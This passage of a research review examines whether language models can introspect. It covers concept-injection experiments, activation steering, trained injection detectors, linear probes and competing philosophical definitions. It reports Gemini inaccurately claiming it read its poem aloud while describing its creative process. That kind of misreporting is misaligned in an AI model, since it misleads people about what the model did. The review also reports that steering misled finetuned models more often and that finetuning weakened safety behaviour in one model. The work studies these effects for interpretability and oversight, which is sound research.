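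A simple statistical model explains why this kind of training should work. Suppose activations vary around their usual values in a way described by a covariance matrix Σ, and an injection adds αv. The best possible detector measures the shift along the direction that stands out most from ordinary variation, and its sensitivity is:

d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In one dimension, d′ is the size of the injection divided by the usual spread of activations along v. If the spread is 2 and the injection adds 6, d′ is 3. Doubling the injection strength doubles d′. The calculation is linear, so a model can easily learn it. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% by a strength of 2.

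### An ability revealed or a detector installed

The same simplicity is a reason to doubt that Rivera and Africa's training revealed introspection. Ferrara's probe does a similar calculation, and nobody would call the probe introspective. Finetuning might build such a probe into the model and connect its output to the word "yes".

Rivera and Africa's transfer tests support this suspicion. They computed vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods, rescaled them to the same length and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The model detected 96% of the vectors at a similarity of 0.91, but only 1% to 3% at 0.29. Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to detect a particular family of directions, not anomalies in general. The training data encouraged this by including random vectors for which the correct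 answer was no.

Even so, Rivera and Africa describe finetuning as redirecting a computation that already existed. In finetuned Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by different concepts start out in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one by the last layer. A single linear formula predicts the final change well for concepts the researchers hadn't used to fit it, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. A formula of the same kind predicts the changes in the original model almost as well, at 0.79, but the direction it predicts there doesn't trigger a detection in the finetuned model. In their account, the original model already transformed the injection in an orderly way, and training changed the resulting direction to one that leads to a report.

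The trained models' reports of injections had little connection with the rest of their behaviour. Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. After learning to detect injections, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often, and Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that the trained models stayed coherent under strong steering that had made the original models write gibberish. Finetuning also cut Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0% and weakened safety behaviour in the one model tested for it.

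The more a method adds to a model, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the model could already do. Finetuning changes weights throughout the network and can install a detector. The constant vector is much less able to do that, so its 74.7 points are better evidence of an existing ability than Rivera and Africa's 95.5%. Ordinary preference training is more informative still, despite its modest results, because it includes no injections, so what OLMo gained from multilingual preference pairs wasn't a detector built for this test.

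### Formats that bring false reports back

The post-trained model's ability to detect injections also depends on the role it is playing. Gemma detected fewer injections when Macar and colleagues removed the markup that separates the speakers' turns, left out the speakers' roles, or swapped the roles so that the user had to do the detecting. It still detected a significant number and made no false claims.

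False reports returned when the prompt was a third-person narrative about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, and when it asked the model to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. A story in which the AI detects something is probably more interesting than one in which it detects nothing, and a writer who has Bob say yes hasn't made a false claim about anyone real. The model seems to say "no" on control trials mostly when it writes as the assistant it learned to be in post-training. When it writes as a narrator, it may go back to something like the base model's habit of continuing the document plausibly.

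The wording of the question can have a similar effect within an ordinary chat. One version of the prompt told the model that an injected thought might feel like a strong association or something "on the tip of your tongue". Another didn't mention injections and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B made more false claims and detected fewer injections with both of these prompts than with the standard one. A lower threshold would have increased both false claims and detections, so these prompts must have reduced the models' sensitivity.

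## Whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection

Even if a model can tell injection trials from control trials, and a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain how, it may have noticed only that something was odd, without recognising that the oddity was in its own state. Researchers have proposed several definitions of introspection, and the same correct "yes" would count under some but not others.

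### How much a causal link proves

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the least demanding definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They don't require introspection to be immediate or to give access to one's own mind that nobody else has, though many philosophers ascribe both features to human introspection.

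One of their cases fails even this test. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed steps such as brainstorming and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. It was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work, in which case nothing links its account to what happened inside the model.

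Their other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model divides each word's score s by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(s/T) over all words)

If there are two candidate words and one scores 2 higher, the model picks it about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. The user's software sets the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it. When Gemini was asked only to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged its temperature to be low, because the sentence was plain and factual. At 1.5 it wrote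 about "relentless hordes" and judged its temperature to be high.

Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as minimal introspection, since the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence shaped the answer. Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude them, because the temperature affected the answer through text the model had written.

A correct yes after an injection meets the causal-link definition because it is accurate and the injection caused it. But a yes that came only from a loss of confidence in "no" would also be accurate and caused by the injection. Comșa and Shanahan do require the causal connection to be "relevant", and *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that the definition is plausible only once someone specifies what kind of causal process it requires.

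### What an outsider could find out

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a causal link between a state and a report of it is not enough for introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can correctly say whether they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the answer, but the person hasn't introspected, and anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

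Song and colleagues therefore require the model to do better than an outsider could for the same effort. Its process for learning about its own state must satisfy

reliability of the model's process > reliability of P

for every process P that needs no more computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. It only has to beat the alternatives, because otherwise people might as well use an external evaluator.

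They then tested the temperature reports of four GPT and Gemini models, running each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence with no adjective, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Every model nearly always said its temperature was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none of the judgements were more accurate than guessing.

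An outsider who sees only the conversation has to guess whether a thought was injected, because the text is the same either way. The model has a modest advantage over this outsider. With the cautious figures used earlier for Opus 4.1, a 20% detection rate and a 3% false positive rate, the model answers correctly on 58.5% of trials, compared with 50% for the outsider.

An outsider who can also read the activations is harder for the model to outperform. Ferrara's linear probes, for example, detected interventions in two models whose own detection was no better than chance. Song and colleagues would credit a model with introspection if an outsider needed a "computationally intensive probe" to get the same information. A linear probe takes little computation to run, but someone has to train it on labelled examples first, and it is unclear from the definition whether that training counts as part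 of the computation. If the definition is applied strictly and the outsider has free access to the activations, most of the injection reports probably don't count as introspective.

Song and colleagues suggest that the definition of introspection could also exclude states that are too "low level". For example, they doubt that a model would be introspecting if it reported the value of a single neuron, even if it had a very efficient way of finding that value. A thought of bread seems high-level enough, but a model that says yes might be responding to something much simpler.

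### States that are about other states

In 2023, the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish proposed a definition of introspection meant to cover animals and machines as well as people. As Comșa and Shanahan quote it, a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along. An injected thought is certainly current, unlike the lasting preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o.

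It is less clear that models use the information for anything except answering the question. Rivera and Africa trained models to report injections very accurately, but steering then misled those models on factual questions more often than it had before the training. If the models had used their detection to control their behaviour, they would have become harder to mislead. This result comes from specially trained models, though, and nobody has run the same comparison on Opus 4.1.

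Singh and colleagues set the strictest criterion. They agree with Song and colleagues that introspection requires information an outsider couldn't get from the input, and they express this condition using mutual information. If t is the text, h the activations and y the correct answer, then I(t; y) must be low and I(h; y) high. In a concept injection experiment with injections on half the trials, y has one bit of entropy. The text is the same on every trial, so I(t; y) is zero, while I(h; y) is the full bit because the activations show whether a concept was injected.

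They argue that this isn't enough. A language model does everything by computing over its activations. When it classifies a film review as positive, it computes the answer from its own activations, and nobody calls that introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Introspection in their strong sense has to be second-order, meaning that the computation is about another of the model's states or processes. Taking another state as input doesn't qualify, since every layer does that.

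One sign of a separate second-order process would be that it can fail on its own. A failure in ordinary processing gives a wrong answer, while a failure in monitoring can leave the answer right but make the model far too confident or too doubtful about it.

Singh and colleagues argue only against the claim that models have a dedicated capacity for inspecting their own activations. They acknowledge that another tradition, including Carruthers, treats self-knowledge as a kind of inference. That kind of self-knowledge is comparatively easy for a model to achieve, but they don't think recent claims about introspective awareness refer to it.

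### A rule that reports altered activations

To show how little an accurate report proves, Singh and colleagues imagine a model in which injections make the activation vector longer. Inside it, a feature that responds to long vectors directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". In its simplest form this is a threshold rule:

if ‖h‖ > c, write "my activations were altered"

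Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector and c is a fixed threshold. Suppose the length is normally 100 and c is 110. An injection of length 50, perpendicular to the original vector, raises the length to √(100² + 50²) ≈ 112, so the model reports it. A perpendicular injection of length 40 raises it only to about 108, so the model does not report it. The model gives no false positives as long as ordinary vectors stay shorter than 110.

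A model that followed this rule would detect some injections, miss others and give no false alarms, and it would report an injection before writing anything else. Its transcripts could look a lot like Lindsey's, even though the rule mentions thoughts and researchers only in the words it prints.

| Definition | A correct yes after an injection | The threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspective | Introspective, if any reliable causal link will do |
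| Song and colleagues | Introspective compared with a reader of the text, doubtful compared with a probe | Probably not, since vector length is low-level and easy to measure |
| Kammerer and Frankish | Depends on whether the model represents the state and can use the information | The same |
| Singh and colleagues | Not shown to be introspective | Not shown to be introspective |

The rule is harder to dismiss than it looks, because it does respond to the model's own processing, and one could insist that the feature represents "altered activations". Singh and colleagues reply with an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what calling something a "representation" adds to an explanation in such cases. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature. Saying that the strip represents the temperature explains no more than saying that it reliably bends, unless the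 system uses the strip as a stand-in for the temperature.

Gemma3-27B doesn't detect injected concepts by vector length, because Macar and colleagues found that longer concept vectors are no easier for it to detect. But the argument applies to any cue, including one spread over the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers in Gemma's circuit. Singh and colleagues say that the circuit is consistent with ordinary anomaly detection, and that the work doesn't determine whether any part of it is second-order. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes its findings as evidence for a "functional" metacognitive reading, in which the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. That is a weaker claim, since a sentiment classifier with a cautious threshold would also process information and regulate its expression.

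Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence would come from checking whether the signal generalises as its supposed content would require. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Results so far are poor. Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors, Gemma never noticed injected monument concepts, and Rivera and Africa's trained models noticed little outside the family of vectors they were trained on. These models seem to respond to something narrower than abnormal processing, although narrowness alone doesn't make a signal first-order.

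They also propose separating the content from the cue. For the threshold rule, a researcher could lengthen the activation vector without adding a concept, and add a concept while keeping the length at 100. Unlike a model that tracks length, a model that tracks interventions would respond whenever there was one. The further requirement that other parts of the model use the signal, for example to hedge or correct an answer, is close to the one in Kammerer and Frankish's definition.

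Singh and colleagues offer no criterion that would directly establish second-order computation, which they attribute to disagreement among philosophers about what makes one state represent another. If a model hasn't been shown to meet their definition, that is partly because nobody knows how to show it.

### A model obsessed with sushi

Singh and colleagues tested a more tractable question, whether a model can tell an injection from an oddity in its prompt. Lindsey compared trials with an injection against trials with nothing unusual, so a model that simply noticed irregularities would pass. Singh and colleagues therefore added what they call the gaslight condition, in which they leave the activations alone and start the prompt with about twenty sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi", "Sushi is life" and "The key to happiness is sushi".

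They used 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich, malice and vagueness. They collected 500 samples per concept for the obsession prompts. For injections, they first ran 500 samples in total at each combination of layer and strength, or about 16 per concept. They then reran the settings at which the model was most often right, with 250 samples per concept. Choosing the settings this way favours the models.

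In the version with two answers, the prompt tells the model that the researcher injects a thought on half the trials, and the model begins its reply with a number for "injected" or "not injected". No option mentions the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved roughly as Claude had, detecting some injections with very few false positives. Both also called obsession prompts injections. Rates for three of the models are:

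| Trials on which the model claimed an injection | Nothing unusual | Injection | Obsession prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to claim an injection when it had read about an obsession as when it had received an injection. Qwen2.5-72B missed every injection, so we can't learn much from it about how a successful detector works.

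In the three-answer version, the model reads that the researcher will inject a thought on a third of trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest. It then has to identify which kind of trial it is in. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often. Gemma mostly chose "nothing" and didn't distinguish injection from prompt manipulation either.

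The wording of the question affected the results. Singh and colleagues wrote each question both as a bare instruction and as a conversation in which the model has already answered "Ok." When the question had two possible answers, the Llama models reproduced Lindsey's pattern with both wordings, Qwen-3-32B reproduced it only with the bare instruction, and the Qwen2.5 models never did. In each case where a model reproduced the pattern, it failed to distinguish the manipulations reliably when given three possible answers.

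With the conversational wording, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model named an injection and a prompt as the cause about equally often, which is the failure Singh and colleagues emphasise. But when it reported that something had happened, it named an injection more often after an injection (52%) than after an obsession prompt (38%). The difference is small, and the results for injections varied a lot between concepts.

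### Being wrong about the cause

In the bottom row of that table, Llama had just read twenty sentences telling it to be obsessed with something, yet on 55% of trials it answered that nobody had manipulated anything. Any reader of the prompt could have answered correctly without introspection. On these trials Llama failed to read the prompt or to understand the task, which leaves open how well it monitors its own state.

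Understanding the task would also help on injection trials. A model with only a simple anomaly detector could reason that something is unusual, that the prompt contains no suspicious sentences, and that the cause must therefore be an injection. It would pass the three-way test without any second-order representation, and so without monitoring its own state in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. They accept that passing wouldn't establish such a representation. A model could also fail the test even though it monitors its own state.

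The two-answer results have a similar problem. A prompt about being obsessed with sushi changes the model's text and also its activations, presumably by making sushi unusually prominent in them. If the model notices this and has to choose between "injected" and "not injected", it may correctly report that its state is unusual but misidentify the cause, just as someone whose heart is racing from too much coffee may report the racing accurately but attribute it to nerves.

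However, the experiment doesn't show that the model noticed its state on those trials. It could have responded to the strange sentences and answered "injected" because that was the only option for a trial with something strange in it. A follow-up could distinguish these explanations by keeping the obsession prompt and subtracting the sushi direction from the model's activations. If the model then stopped claiming injection, its answer would depend on how prominent sushi was in its state; otherwise, the strange text would be enough to produce the claim.

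Strange text doesn't always make a model claim an injection. Lederman and Mahowald inserted an out-of-place concept word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and their two large models claimed an injection only when there was one. But one odd word is a far weaker disturbance than twenty commands, and these models were larger.

A more technical doubt is that the injections may have acted much like changes to the prompt. In the main experiments, the best settings were all in early layers (layer 2 for Llama-3.1-70B, layers 2 and 8 for Gemma, and layers 4 and 8 for Qwen-3-32B). Singh and colleagues built each vector from the activations at the concept word, such as "sushi" in "tell me something about sushi". At layer 2 the model has done very little processing, so that vector must still be close to the input vector for "sushi". Adding it to the words "Trial 1: What do you detect?"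 may be nearly the same as mixing a little of the input vector for "sushi" into theirs. If so, a model that identified the injection as a manipulation of its prompt would be close to correct.

The researchers did try later layers, and the models were no better there. But for Llama and Qwen, they scaled every vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 8. A vector of that size usually disturbs a model much less in late layers, where the residual stream vectors are longer. The experiment would be more convincing with injections in the middle layers, at strengths matched to the length of the residual stream vectors there.

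Singh and colleagues established that several open models, in these settings, don't spontaneously distinguish an injection from an obsessive prompt. That undermines any claim that a yes from these models specifically means "someone changed my activations". It is weaker evidence against the claim that the yes reports an unusual internal state.

### A sentence and a thought in the same place

Lindsey tested whether models can keep thoughts apart from text by injecting a word over an unrelated sentence. The Claude models could often repeat the sentence exactly or, if asked for their thought instead, give the injected word. Lindsey concludes that models have some ability to distinguish earlier internal representations from the text they were given.

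If Claude had processed the injected word as part of its input, it should have mixed the word into the sentence. So at least in these models, an injection and text at the same position don't simply merge. Llama-3.1-70B's confusion in the three-way test may therefore be due as much to the model and the early layer as to injection in general.

Still, the two experiments set different tasks. When the question already directs Claude to its thoughts or to the text, Claude only has to retrieve what fits, not say where the word came from. It could do this without representing a thought as a thought. Early layers mostly carry information about which words are in the text, while later layers carry more information about what those words are associated with. Attention heads that copy words could draw on the text, and heads that retrieve associations could draw on the injected word. The question would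 determine which heads have more influence on the answer.

The naming half is also open to the usual objection about steering, that the injection itself may push the model to say the word. The copying half avoids this objection because the injection can only interfere with copying. A harder version of the test would ask a neutral question, such as where the word "bread" came from, with the word in the sentence on some trials and injected by the researcher on others. A model that answered correctly would be identifying the word's source on its own.

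### Reports that go around the state

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise a problem that affects nearly all experiments on self-reports, including this one. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes with it. They hope that the influence runs like this:

intervention → internal state → report

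But the intervention might change the state and separately cause the report. The report would then be correct without depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For instance, a hint in the prompt may affect the model's reasoning and independently lead the model to mention the hint.

They also give a human example. Someone who has read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* may correctly say that they are relying on the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They may say so because they know that people generally do it. They have introspected only if they notice the heuristic operating in their own thinking. The distinction matters in practice because memorised knowledge about oneself may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, while a report that depends on the state it describes should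 change when that state changes.

Naming an injected thought is highly vulnerable to bypassing, since the vector can supply the word directly. Morris and Plunkett thought detection was less vulnerable. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to injection, so they saw no way for it to make a model claim an injection except through the model's changed internal state. At first, they described the detection experiment as the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out bypassing.

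A commenter then persuaded them to add a note that detection might not avoid the problem after all. The commenter suggested imagining that you are writing a play about the neuroscientist Wilder Penfield, and someone bets you $1,000 that you can't work in the word "aardvark" naturally. You write a scene in which Penfield stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether they feel anything, and the patient says yes, they see an aardvark. You aren't seeing an aardvark yourself, and you wrote the "yes" only to set up the word. A steered model might likewise say yes only to set up the word it is being steered toward.

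Lindsey responded to this comment with a version of the prompt that lets the model talk about any concept after answering no, and Opus 4.1's results with it make the aardvark explanation less likely. Someone else in the discussion proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher tells the model that any injected thoughts will be about trains, for example, then injects "ocean" and asks whether it detects an injected thought. If the injection only made the model more likely to steer toward talking about the ocean, the model would have little reason to say yes.

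The idea of bypassing is harder to apply to injection than to the prompt hint, because an injection can affect the answer only by altering the activations. If a yes means that the activations are unusual, no route to that answer bypasses them, and even a yes that comes from lost confidence depends on them. If a yes means that the model has recognised a thought as such, any route that leaves out the recognition is a bypass. The threshold rule is a bypass only in the second sense, because its report depends directly on vector length but involves no recognition.

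Training can make bypassing worse. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that models finetuned in the ordinary way to report an internal signal came to rely on other things that correlated with it. They then trained models on signals whose values they had deliberately changed, so that the correlated clues no longer helped and the models had to learn to read the signal itself. These models more accurately reported both injected and naturally occurring signals, particularly on data unlike their training data.

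This is good evidence that a model can learn to make reports that depend on the state they describe, which would satisfy Morris and Plunkett's main concern. Singh and colleagues could still object that finetuning installed a detector for this purpose, and that the detector may read a signal accurately, as a good thermostat does, without representing it as the model's own.
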